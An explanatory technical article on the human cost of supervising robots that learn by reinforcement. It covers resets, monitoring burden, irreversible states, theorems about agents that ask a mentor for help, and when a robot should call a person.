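# The cost of human intervention when robots learn by reinforcement

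## Why a learning robot needs someone to watch it

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program, called the agent, controls the machine, tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. In simulation, this training can run unattended for days. A physical robot can rarely train alone for that long, because it eventually gets into a situation it cannot undo and a person has to step in. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to reduce the work people do in helping the robot and in watching for when it needs help.

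Suppose a robot arm is learning to pick up a mug and set it down on a coaster. In an early attempt, the gripper knocks the mug off the table. The arm still works and the program keeps running, so the gripper closes on empty air thousands of times until somebody picks the mug up off the floor. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of an arm that has pushed an object off a table to introduce this problem, and one of its simulated tasks involves a mug.

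### What the agent computes

At every step the robot is in some *state*: here, the positions of the gripper and the mug, and whether the gripper is holding the mug. The agent picks an *action*, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The state changes, and a *reward* arrives. In the mug task of Xie and colleagues the reward is 1 when the mug and the gripper are both close to their targets, and 0 at all other times. The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its *policy*, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected sum of rewards,

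$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $R_0$ is the reward at the first step, $R_1$ the reward at the next, and so on. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies a hundred steps ahead is worth $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, now.

Many agents do not learn the policy directly from this sum. They first estimate a *Q-value* for each state and action: the discounted reward to expect after taking that action and following the policy from then on. Q-values have to satisfy a consistency condition,

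$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the next action. The agent keeps its past steps in a store, the *replay buffer*, draws samples from it, and nudges its estimates until the two sides agree.

Robots usually practice in *episodes*, short attempts that all begin from similar starting states. Between episodes, an intervention called a *reset* puts the robot and its surroundings back in a starting state. Simulated benchmarks typically provide a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Software can do this without human effort, but when a real robot knocks a mug off a table, someone has to pick it up.

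### Why the agent does not detect that the mug is gone

Before the fall, the reward was zero at nearly every step, because an untrained arm almost never gets a mug onto a coaster by luck. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), a review of experience with real robots, compares the task to finding a needle in a haystack of zero reward. After the fall the reward is still zero, so it gives the agent no sign that an accident has happened.

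The Q-values don't help at this stage either. If every reward in the buffer is zero, the consistency condition reduces to $Q(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$, which an estimate of zero everywhere satisfies. In fact, a competent policy that needed a hundred steps would be worth about 0.37 with the mug on the table, while every policy is worth 0 once the mug is on the floor. The agent can learn the higher value only from successes, which it hasn't had yet.

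Suppose the agent has learned to give the empty table a lower estimate than the table with the mug. It still has no way to fetch a person, because its actions are ordinarily all movements, so it picks the least bad movement and carries on. The objective doesn't mark the state as final either. Many simulators end the episode when a robot falls over, but somebody had to program that check. In the irreversible tasks that Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) built for *Leave no Trace*, the episode does not end when a puck leaves the workspace or a simulated animal jumps off a cliff, and the agent stays where it is until a reset.

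Such a check is hard to write for a physical robot, which may have only a camera image to go by. The 2021 review treats it as an open question how to recognise from an image that an object has fallen out of a bin. Checking for lack of movement would not work either, because a robot can be stuck and still move. Xie and colleagues include a maze with trenches that the agent can move around in but cannot leave. The arm above the empty table can likewise move freely without achieving anything.

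At ten actions a second, the robot adds 36,000 steps to its replay buffer every hour, whether or not the mug is still on the table. If the mug falls after the first hour and nobody checks for eight more, eight ninths of the stored experience comes from a table with no mug, and so does most of what the agent samples for learning. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that an agent needs both good and bad attempts to learn which actions are better, and that failures alone cannot train a usable Q-function. Without a mug, the arm can only fail. For a grasping robot, the engineers therefore started with a hand-written policy that succeeded 15 to 30 per cent of the time. They let the learned policy collect data only once it succeeded in more than about 20 per cent of attempts, a threshold they offer as a rule of thumb.

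### Reversible and irreversible states

One can draw each possible situation, or state, as a point and each change the robot can cause as an arrow between points. A much simplified version of the mug task has five states.

| State | Situation | States the arm can bring about next |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | Mug on the table, gripper empty | B |
| B | Mug in the gripper | A, C, D |
| C | Mug on the coaster | B |
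| D | Mug on the floor, arm over the table | E |
| E | Mug on the floor, arm folded away | D |

The arm can move between A, B and C in any order, so these states form one connected part. D and E form another. The only arrow between the two parts goes from B to D, when the gripper lets go beyond the edge. Xie and colleagues call a state *reversible* if it lies in the same connected part as the starting states, and *irreversible* otherwise. A, B and C are therefore reversible, while D and E are irreversible because the robot cannot get back from them to A on its own. Nothing irreversible can happen in an environment where every state can be reached from every other. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a door that a fixed arm can always open or close again.

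The definition depends on the robot. D would be reversible for an arm on wheels that could reach the floor. The definition also doesn't specify how much a person can repair. Picking up a mug takes seconds, but a robot learning to weld or to cut food with a knife uses up its material, and someone has to bring more.

A half-trained agent can also stay stuck for hours in a state that a better policy could get out of. Sharma and colleagues found in simulation that agents without frequent resets drifted away from the useful part of the task, with the gripper ending up in the corners of the table. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) list the situations, not necessarily irreversible, in which operators of a widely used training method had to step in. The arm oscillated around one spot, moved steadily away from the object because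 of wrong Q-values, ran into an obstacle, or jammed close to its target.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) go further in *UniIntervene*, arguing that safe attempts that make no progress account for most of the human effort in this kind of training. A small study for *Q-OIL* (2026) is consistent with this. Eight people familiar with remote control of robots each supervised a simulated robot during training on three tasks, and they tended to step in when progress stalled. Their corrective action was better than the robot's own, by the study's measure, in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, so they often recognised a problem without having a clearly better move to offer. Accidents, such as a mug falling to the floor, are the clearest reason to keep a person nearby, but stalling is probably the more frequent one.

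### What the person's work consists of

An *intervention* is any action by a person that changes the course of the robot's learning or work. It can be a reset, a blocked action, or a *takeover*, in which the person steers the robot for a while and then hands control back. Each intervention has several kinds of cost.

An operator has to keep watching a learning robot even when nothing happens. According to the 2021 review, most robot learning experiments up to that time had one robot and one operator who monitored it closely. Liu and colleagues list fatigue, uneven response times and wages for every hour of training as the drawbacks of constant vigilance. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mulligan* that when trials start from evenly spread positions, an improving policy makes fewer mistakes and the operator becomes "increasingly passive".

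The person watching has to decide whether the robot needs help. A gripper that has pressed against a socket for ten seconds may be jammed, or may be about to slide in. Eysenbach and colleagues note that it is hard to show that *no* policy could recover from a given state. Some methods add to this work by requiring *reversibility labels*, the person's yes-or-no answers on whether the robot can undo a given state.

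Helping a robot is not always quick. *ARMADA* (2025), which presents a system for supervising robots at work, describes a mug that drops from its holder and lands on its side, where even human operators struggle to recover it by remote control. In two older experiments described in the 2021 review, people carried a puck back to a hockey-playing arm, or a legged robot back to the start of a five-metre track. Both stopped after a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 trials, when the people doing the resets began to have back pain.

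A robot that needs a reset sits idle and collects no data until someone performs it, which Eysenbach and colleagues consider the real bottleneck in many tasks. Some mistakes also cause damage. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which trained a small four-legged robot, reports that random exploration loosened screws and sometimes wore out motors, so people had to do maintenance as well as resets.

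As a sum, the cost of a training run is

$$C = w\,(T_{\text{watch}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{help}}) + r\,T_{\text{idle}} + D.$$

Here $w$ is the price of a minute of the person's time, $r$ is the price of a minute in which the robot does nothing useful, and $D$ is the damage. $T_{\text{watch}}$ is the *monitoring burden*, the time a person spends watching or standing ready to act. It excludes time spent deciding and helping, so that no minute is counted twice. The remaining terms make up the *intervention cost*.

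### A worked example

Which terms of the cost are large depends on who notices that the robot needs help. In a *reactive intervention*, a person watching the robot notices. This is the usual arrangement. As Deng and colleagues describe it, the person decides when to step in, and the policy has no mechanism for recognising that it is making no progress. In a *proactive intervention*, the agent itself requests help, so nobody has to watch for the need. Sharma and colleagues represent this mathematically by adding an action that means "ask for help", which uses up part of a fixed budget.

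The numbers in this comparison are invented. The robot needs 600 minutes of practice, during which the mug falls off the table 20 times. Putting it back takes half a minute. A minute of the person's time costs 1 unit, a minute of robot idle time costs 0.5, and each fall does 5 units of damage.

If a person resets the scene after every trial, each trial lasts one minute, and the person stands by throughout and does 600 resets. If a person watches instead, the arm puts the mug back by itself after ordinary attempts, and the person steps in only after a fall, which takes half a minute to confirm. If the agent calls for help, the person works elsewhere and spends a minute and a half per call coming over and judging the situation, and the robot waits ten minutes in total.

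| Arrangement | Resets | Watching (min) | Deciding (min) | Helping (min) | Robot idle (min) | Person's time (min) | Total cost (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after every trial | 600 | 600 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 900 | 1,150 |
| Watching person | 20 | 600 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 620 | 730 |
| Agent that calls, no errors | 20 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Agent that calls, with errors | 20 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 560 | 70 | 450 |

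The person who watches the robot performs 97 per cent fewer resets than the person who resets after every trial, but saves only 31 per cent of the time. They still spend 620 minutes on the run, 600 of them watching. Even if the mug never fell, they would have to watch for those 600 minutes, because nobody could know in advance that it would not fall. A method can therefore sharply reduce resets and still require someone to be there for the whole run.

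An agent that calls for help removes those 600 minutes, and with these numbers each call would have to take 31 minutes of the person's time to cancel the advantage. The comparison overstates the advantage, though, because someone who must be able to arrive within ten minutes is not entirely free to do other things. To the extent that they are waiting, their time still counts as watching.

### Missed calls and false alarms

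The last row of the table shows what happens when the agent doesn't always call at the right moment. It can fail to ask for help when it needs it (a *missed call*) or ask when it doesn't (a *false alarm*). In the example, the agent misses two of the 20 falls, and each time the robot stays stuck for 90 minutes until somebody happens to look in. It also raises 20 false alarms. The person's time rises only from 40 to 70 minutes, but the robot's idle time nearly triples, and the run lasts over 19 hours, compared with a little more than ten for the watched run. If the robot is fragile or the object expensive, missed calls could also lead to damage far more serious than the lost time.

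A robot that requests fewer resets tends to spend more time stuck. Eysenbach and colleagues' agent tries to return to a starting state by itself and requests a reset only after a set number of failed attempts. Raising that number reduces requests but increases the time the agent spends in a hopeless state "learning nothing". Xie and colleagues met the same trade-off with PAINT, an algorithm that requests a reset when its estimate of the state's reversibility falls below a threshold. The agent was stuck for long periods when the threshold was too low and requested too many resets when it was too high.

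Errors can also occur when an intervention ends. On the four-legged robot of 2020, an automatic detector was supposed to resume training once a person had set the robot upright. It sometimes resumed too early, and the researchers had to filter out the spoiled episodes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, observes that continuous monitoring still limits how many robots one can train, but removing it leaves no reliable response to unfamiliar failures.

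### Which costs get counted

Most studies report an *intervention rate*, which can mean the share of robot steps under human control or the number of interventions per unit of robot time. Deng and colleagues use the share of steps, and their method lowered it from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent on average across five tasks on a physical arm. Their objective penalises each step with a human intervention but does not count the time spent watching. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), the share falls from roughly 15–20 per cent early in training to 0–3 per cent near the end. An operator who may have to intervene at any moment still has to be present for the remaining steps, which by then make up at least 97 per cent of the total.

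Human effort can look much larger or smaller depending on how it is measured. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) computes "human effort" from takeover steps alone, which make up a small fraction of the running time, although the person takes part in real time during training. The paper also reports total running time as a proxy for the burden of supervision.

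Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) count human labour more fully in *Zetta-RSR*. Their robots learn from recorded successes rather than from reward, but the supervision is comparable. One operator oversaw four robots, and recording 600 runs with one of their two models took six person-hours, including quiet periods. Two operators had earlier spent four eight-hour days, or 64 person-hours, providing demonstrations. This produced 24 hours of recorded motion, and the rest of the time went on preparation, resets and breaks. These figures exclude the labour of preparing the simulations, which nobody logged.

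A lower intervention rate is thus good evidence that people helped less, but it is weak evidence about $T_{\text{watch}}$ unless someone also recorded how long a person had to be there. The following sections describe which terms of the sum each study measured.

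## What can be proved about learning when mistakes cannot be undone

A person standing by can put a fallen mug back on the table. Whether an agent could learn without that person is partly a mathematical question. Suppose the agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell from its observations so far which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent risks permanent low reward if it tries either action, but if it tries neither, it may miss the high reward.

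Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version with a short proof. In one environment, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it enters a trap, a state where the reward is 0 whatever it does next. A second environment is the same with *a* and *b* swapped, and the agent doesn't know which one it is in. If its first action is *a* with probability $p$, its expected loss over $T$ steps is at least $(1-p)T$ in the first environment and $pT$ in the second. These bounds add up to $T$, so in at least one of the environments the agent's expected loss is at least half of the available reward, however much computing power it has.

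The loss in this argument is the agent's *regret*, its shortfall against a better policy in the same environment. Learning theorists usually want regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, $T$, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Algorithms that achieve this by trying everything do badly when there are traps. Kosoy notes that those with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves more generally that an agent that explores enough to become optimal in the long run eventually makes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either happen or become inaccessible.

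### Three ways out

Most theorems about reinforcement learning assume that the agent can recover from any error. Some assume regular resets, which a person has to perform on a physical robot, and others assume that every state remains reachable from every other. A less obvious variant compares the agent only with what was still possible from the state it reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell does perfectly well by this measure, because all actions there are equally bad.

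Another option is to give the agent knowledge in advance, such as an exact list of forbidden actions or a policy that someone has already found to be safe. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated rover starts from a few places known to be safe and cautiously adds to them as it explores an unknown map. The remaining option is to let the agent ask somebody for help.

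### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, take the route of prior knowledge, and their definition of safety rests on reversibility. An environment is *ergodic* if the agent can get from any state to any other by some policy. Most physical systems are not ergodic, because they can break: a robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restrict the agent to policies that preserve the possibility of return. Absolute certainty would rule out nearly everything, since a freak sequence of events can always wreck the machine, so the user chooses a safety level $\delta$. Suppose that somebody recalls the robot at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. An exploration policy is *$\delta$-safe* if

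$$\max_{\pi_r}\ \Pr\left[\pi_r \text{ leads from } S_T \text{ back to the home state } s_0\right] \ge \delta,$$

where $\pi_r$ is a return policy and the probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. For the helicopter, this means that it can land safely with probability $\delta$ whenever the experiment ends.

Simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of safe states and actions is not enough, because the same action can belong to a safe policy and to an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent repeats it. Nor is it enough to require that some way back exists. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an agent that knows for certain there is one, but doesn't know whether it leads up or left.

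A third idea, planning with the average of all the worlds the agent considers possible, also fails. Suppose the only way out of a hole is a ramp that a rover can climb in one possible world and can never climb in another, and both worlds are equally likely. In the averaged world, every attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying always gets out. In reality, it stays in the hole forever with probability one half. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves similarly that a planner using a learned model cannot avoid an irreversible outcome if it knows only the mean next state.

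Even deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but it makes the robot somewhat more cautious than necessary. They tested it on terrain data from a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. Their simulated rover could descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5, and signals from Earth to the real rover took 16.6 minutes, too long for anyone to step in.

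An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater. Over 15,000 steps it reduced the uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, by 3,214. The safe explorer reduced it by 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98 and by 35,975 at a level of 0.70. Caution increased what the rover learned, because a stuck rover learns very little. But the result depends on the orbital height map the rover had from the start, and a robot in a cluttered kitchen usually has nothing comparable.

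### Reversible does not mean safe

Being able to return is easy to define for any robot. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\phi(s,a) = \sup_\pi \Pr\left[\text{the agent visits } s \text{ again} \mid s, a, \pi\right],$$

the best chance that any later behaviour has of undoing it. They also show that an agent can estimate this without reversibility labels, from the order in which events occur. If the mug is always on the table first and on the floor afterwards, the step between the two is probably irreversible. As a measure of safety, though, reversibility errs in both directions.

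Suppose the arm strikes a bystander on the shoulder and swings back to its starting position. If the state consists only of joint angles and the position of the mug, it is the same as before, so $\phi = 1$ and the blow counts as fully reversible. Adding the bystander to the state helps only partly, because somebody has to decide which features of people and surroundings to include, and a sensor has to measure them. The definition also sets no time limit, so a bruise that heals in two weeks would still count as undone.

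A rule against irreversible steps wrongly rules out any task that requires one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette. An agent that must always be able to return to its starting state cannot break an egg, however large the reward for cooking. The same rule would forbid a welding robot from joining two plates and would count every successful weld as an accident.

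Krakovna and colleagues found further problems with penalizing an agent for making the starting state unreachable. The penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, so after breaking one the agent has no reason to spare the others. It also applies to changes that people cause, which gives an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it.

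Their remedy is a penalty that the task reward can outweigh. It measures the average loss of reachable states compared with what the agent could have reached if it had done nothing. In the five-state mug example, the arm can reach all five states while holding the mug but only two after dropping it, so the loss is three out of five, or 0.6. The older penalty gives its maximum of 1. The new penalty passed tests in small grid worlds, but because it counts lost states, it registers an injury only if the list of states includes injuries.

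Reversibility is therefore a reasonable guide to when a robot will need a reset, but a much weaker guide to when a person should block an action.

### Asking rarely can be fatal

The remaining option is to bring the person back in a smaller role. In the theorems, this person is a *mentor*, who says what they would do in the current state when the agent asks. Every question is a proactive intervention, and the hope is that the agent will ask less often as it learns.

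Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model an agent that can ask a mentor for help. Each step carries some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. They proved that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the probability of catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even though the mentor would certainly avoid it. To rule out near-certain catastrophe in all environments, an algorithm must keep asking at a constant rate.

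The proof places all situations on a line and divides it into many short sections. Each section has one right action, and knowing it doesn't help the agent find the right action in the next section. The agent can only guess in any section where it has never asked for help, and the small harms from wrong guesses add up.

For example, suppose a run of a million steps is divided into 32,000 sections and the agent can ask 1,000 questions. At least 31,000 sections contain no question, and the agent guesses wrong on about half of the steps in those sections, or 484,000 steps. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.0000078, the chance of getting through the whole run is about $e^{-3.8}$, or 2 per cent.

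This construction depends on a mentor whose policy is as irregular as a long series of coin flips. Real people are more consistent. The positive results therefore assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known family simple enough to learn from examples. They also make an assumption about what can be inferred about similar states from the mentor's answer in one state.

### Local generalization

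Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe each state by $n$ numbers, so that two states have a distance between them. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. *Local generalization* requires that, for some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert.$$

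Applying advice from a similar state is almost as safe as asking again. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer.

For the robot arm, suppose that $L$ is 0.02 per centimetre and that the mentor once opened the gripper with the mug ten centimetres inside the edge of the table. If the mug is now half a centimetre from that position, copying the mentor's action adds at most 0.01 to the probability of a catastrophe.

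The assumption is harder to satisfy at the table's edge. The mentor might still let go of the mug one millimetre inside the edge, but the same action one millimetre outside it drops the mug. If the risk jumps from 0 to 1 over those two millimetres, $L$ must be at least 5 per centimetre, which weakens the guarantee. The alternative is to describe the state better, so that "over the table" and "over the floor" are far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or the full description, but it must be able to compute the distance to the nearest relevant earlier state.

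Without this assumption, catastrophe is unavoidable in the worst case, even when the mentor's policy belongs to a simple family.

### The rule for asking

At each step, a default algorithm designed for problems without catastrophes proposes an action. The agent follows the proposal if the mentor chose the same action in a stored state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one. Otherwise, it asks for help, does what the mentor says, and stores the state and the answer. If a robot arm proposes to open its gripper, for example, a nearby state in which the mentor chose to move left doesn't count.

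The store is empty at first, so in the Heaven or Hell problem the agent asks the mentor before its first action and learns which action to take. Under the default algorithm, the agent also asks at randomly chosen steps so that it can learn the mentor's policy. It never sees a reward or gets a reset.

The proof proceeds by *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

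1. If somebody revealed the mentor's action at every step, standard algorithms would make only about $d \log T$ wrong predictions, where $d$ measures the complexity of the family of policies. An agent that asks at only $k$ random steps out of $T$ makes at most about $T/k$ times as many mistakes.
2. The distance rule limits what a mistake can cost. The agent acts alone only in familiar states, so by local generalization each mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe. The total extra risk is at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of mistakes.
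3. Avoiding catastrophe is not yet the same as earning reward. Plaut and colleagues divide the agent's shortfall into the part that comes from being in worse states than the mentor would be in and the part that comes from acting worse than the mentor in the states it does reach. They show that the whole is at most $T+1$ times the bound from the second reduction. Roughly speaking, even if leaving the mentor's path cost all the remaining reward, the agent would rarely leave it.

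They set $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes grows as $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ and the cost of each shrinks as $T^{-2/(2n+2)}$. The total extra risk is their product, $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which approaches zero for long runs. Multiplying by $T$ gives the final theorem: both the regret and the number of questions grow at most as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

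The exponent is always below 1, so both averages per step tend to zero. This solves a problem left open at the end of the 2024 paper. According to Plaut and colleagues, no earlier theorem gave such a guarantee for irreversible environments with infinitely many states. Regret here means the shortfall against the mentor, so if the mentor drops mugs, the agent may drop them too.

### A million steps

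The exponent depends heavily on $n$, the number of quantities that describe a state. The table uses 1 for all constants and an assumed rate of ten steps a second, so a million steps take about 28 hours.

| Dimensions $n$ | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Average time between questions | Longer run needed to halve the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3.2 seconds | 16 times |
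| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 1 second | 64 times |
| 3 | 7/8 | 178,000 | 0.6 seconds | 256 times |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 0.2 seconds | 4.2 million times |

One dimension might describe a gripper on a rail. Ten are enough for the seven joint angles of an arm and the three coordinates of a mug. With ten dimensions, the agent asks for help at more than half of its steps, and halving that rate would take a run over four million times as long. The bound on regret grows as fast as the number of requests, so if constants are ignored, it allows the agent to lose more than half of the available reward.

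The threshold $\varepsilon$ also loosens, to about 0.28 with ten dimensions. If each quantity runs from 0 to 1, a state still counts as familiar when its nearest precedent is a quarter of that range away.

These are not forecasts for a real robot, because the constants, which include the complexity of the mentor's policy and the spread of the states, could make the bounds much worse, and a particular environment could be much easier than the worst case. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. One of its steps is very slow to compute, and the algorithm also assumes that the agent observes the full state. The researchers expect that recorded demonstrations could considerably reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

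### Other theorems about mentors

Other proofs reach smaller numbers by making stronger assumptions. Kosoy's agent chooses among a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its mentor. It acts alone only if the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis that is still plausible, and otherwise lets the mentor decide. If constants are ignored, a planning horizon of a million steps requires only about 32 handovers. But the bound grows at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so a hundred hypotheses multiply it by a thousand or more. The number of states must also be finite. Under these assumptions, the agent can do better than its mentor, who only has to avoid traps and sometimes take the best action.

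*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) lets the learner request trial runs of a policy it specifies. In a large class of environments, the number of steps in these trials grows only as $\log T$, and the regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that both grow in proportion to $T$ in the worst case, because the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. On a physical robot, someone would also have to run the trials somewhere failure would do no harm.

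*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes much weaker assumptions about the world. Its agent keeps the most probable models of its environment, enough to cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief, and plans for the worst case among them. It defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. The probability of deferring tends to zero, and the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. With high probability, the agent also never causes an event of a specified kind for the first time, even if its designers never thought to forbid that event. However, the calculations are intractable in general, and the theorem gives no rate at which deferrals become rarer.

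Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give such rates for a simpler agent of this type in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls too low, and also at random moments. The random takeovers become less frequent over time, but each one slowly gets longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, takeovers on their schedule last about 230 steps by step one million, with about 100 steps of independent work between them, so the mentor is still in control about 70 per cent of the time. By step one trillion, that share has fallen to about 4 per cent. Supervision described as "vanishing" in a theorem can therefore still last for a robot's whole working life.

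### The mentor's time

All these theorems measure how often a mentor helps, which corresponds to the deciding and helping terms in the cost of a training run. They assume the mentor is always available and answers before the robot's next step, so they leave out the burden of monitoring and any time the robot spends waiting. The next section covers the cost of a single query, which the theorems also leave out.

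A person who has to answer within a tenth of a second must already be watching the robot. Even at one question every three seconds, the best case in the table, nobody could do other work in between. If questions were rare enough for the mentor to work elsewhere while on call, the robot would need a safe way to pause until the answer came. An arm can usually stop safely while holding a mug, but not just after throwing something.

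The guarantee for the distance rule also depends on never confusing an unfamiliar state with a familiar one. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. A false alarm takes a little of the mentor's time, but failing to detect an unfamiliar state can be the irreparable mistake. The theorem doesn't establish how much error the rule can tolerate.

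*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor, partly because supervising every deployed system may be impractical. At each step, the agent either follows a policy that works in familiar situations or abstains, which is always safe but earns nothing. If rewards vary gradually across situations, and situations are drawn from a fixed distribution, a cautious agent can keep its total regret growing more slowly than the number of steps.

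An agent that always acts at its first opportunity can have infinite expected regret, because there may be no limit to the harm from a single mistake. If every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that regret will grow slowly. An agent that abstains does not learn what would have happened if it had acted, so it may stay idle even where acting would have been fine. The approach also requires an action that is safe in every state. Standing still may be safe for an arm above a table, but switching off the motor is not safe for a helicopter in the air.

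## When a call for help is worth its price

To decide whether to call somebody, a robot needs a price for the call, which the theorems about mentors leave out. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot is stuck, $c$ the cost of a call, and $L$ the loss that the call would prevent if the robot really is stuck. A robot that calls pays $c$ whether or not it was stuck, while one that carries on loses $pL$ on average. It should therefore call when

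$$pL > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

In the experiments described in a later section, PAINT uses a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if the loss is exactly twice the price of a call.

The rule assumes that help always works. If a person can free the robot in only a fraction $h$ of cases, the threshold rises to $c/(hL)$. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) allows for this by treating the operator's expertise, and whether help is likely to speed up the task, as things the robot cannot observe directly. Its reward penalises both ineffective and unnecessary alerts.

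### Two robots with different thresholds

The numbers here are invented. As in the earlier worked example, a minute of the person's time costs 1 unit and a minute of robot idle time costs 0.5.

One robot works in a room where a person sits at a desk. Answering a call takes half a minute. Without a call, the person would notice a stuck robot after ten minutes on average, so $c$ is 0.5 and $L$ is 5.

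The other robot runs overnight. Answering a call takes someone 90 minutes, including travel, and they arrive an hour after the call. If the robot gets stuck and nobody comes, it waits for the day shift at 8 a.m.

| Situation | $c$ | $L$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the room | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Overnight, 11 p.m. | 90 | 240 | 0.375 |
| Overnight, 3 a.m. | 90 | 120 | 0.75 |
| Overnight, 6 a.m. | 90 | 30 | 3 (never call) |
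| Overnight, 11 p.m., a stuck arm also burns out a motor worth 960 | 90 | 1,200 | 0.075 |

The overnight threshold for calling rises towards morning because a call then saves less idle time. If the motor is fragile, the threshold falls to a fifth of its value, and the robot should call even more readily than the one with a person in the room.

Standby pay for the night is not part of $c$, because the employer owes it whether or not the robot calls. It affects whether the robot is worth running overnight, but not when the robot should call.

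### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose the robot decides by its estimate $p$, but the true probability is $q$. The error matters only if $p$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of the threshold, in which case the robot makes the wrong choice and loses $|qL - c|$ on average.

If the estimate is 0.05 but the true value is 0.15, the overnight robot with the fragile motor doesn't call for help. That costs 180 units on average, while a call would have cost 90. With a sturdy motor, the threshold for calling is 0.375, so the robot wouldn't call at either value and the error makes no difference.

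Low thresholds therefore require accurate estimates of rare events, which are hard to check. In twenty situations like this one, the robot would be stuck once on average if its estimate were right, and three times if the true probability were three times as high. Chance could easily produce that difference. A consistent error is easier to correct. If the estimates are always a third of the true probability, cutting the threshold to a third gives the right decisions.

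### When waiting brings information

Suppose the robot in the shared room has its gripper pressed against a socket. The probability that it is stuck is $p = 0.2$, and in two minutes the robot will know for certain whether it is. Calling now costs 0.5, and ignoring the problem costs 1 on average. Waiting costs nothing if the robot turns out to be fine. If it is stuck, waiting costs 1 for the idle time plus 0.5 for the call, so the average cost of waiting is 0.3. The robot should therefore wait, even though $p$ is twice the calling threshold of 0.1.

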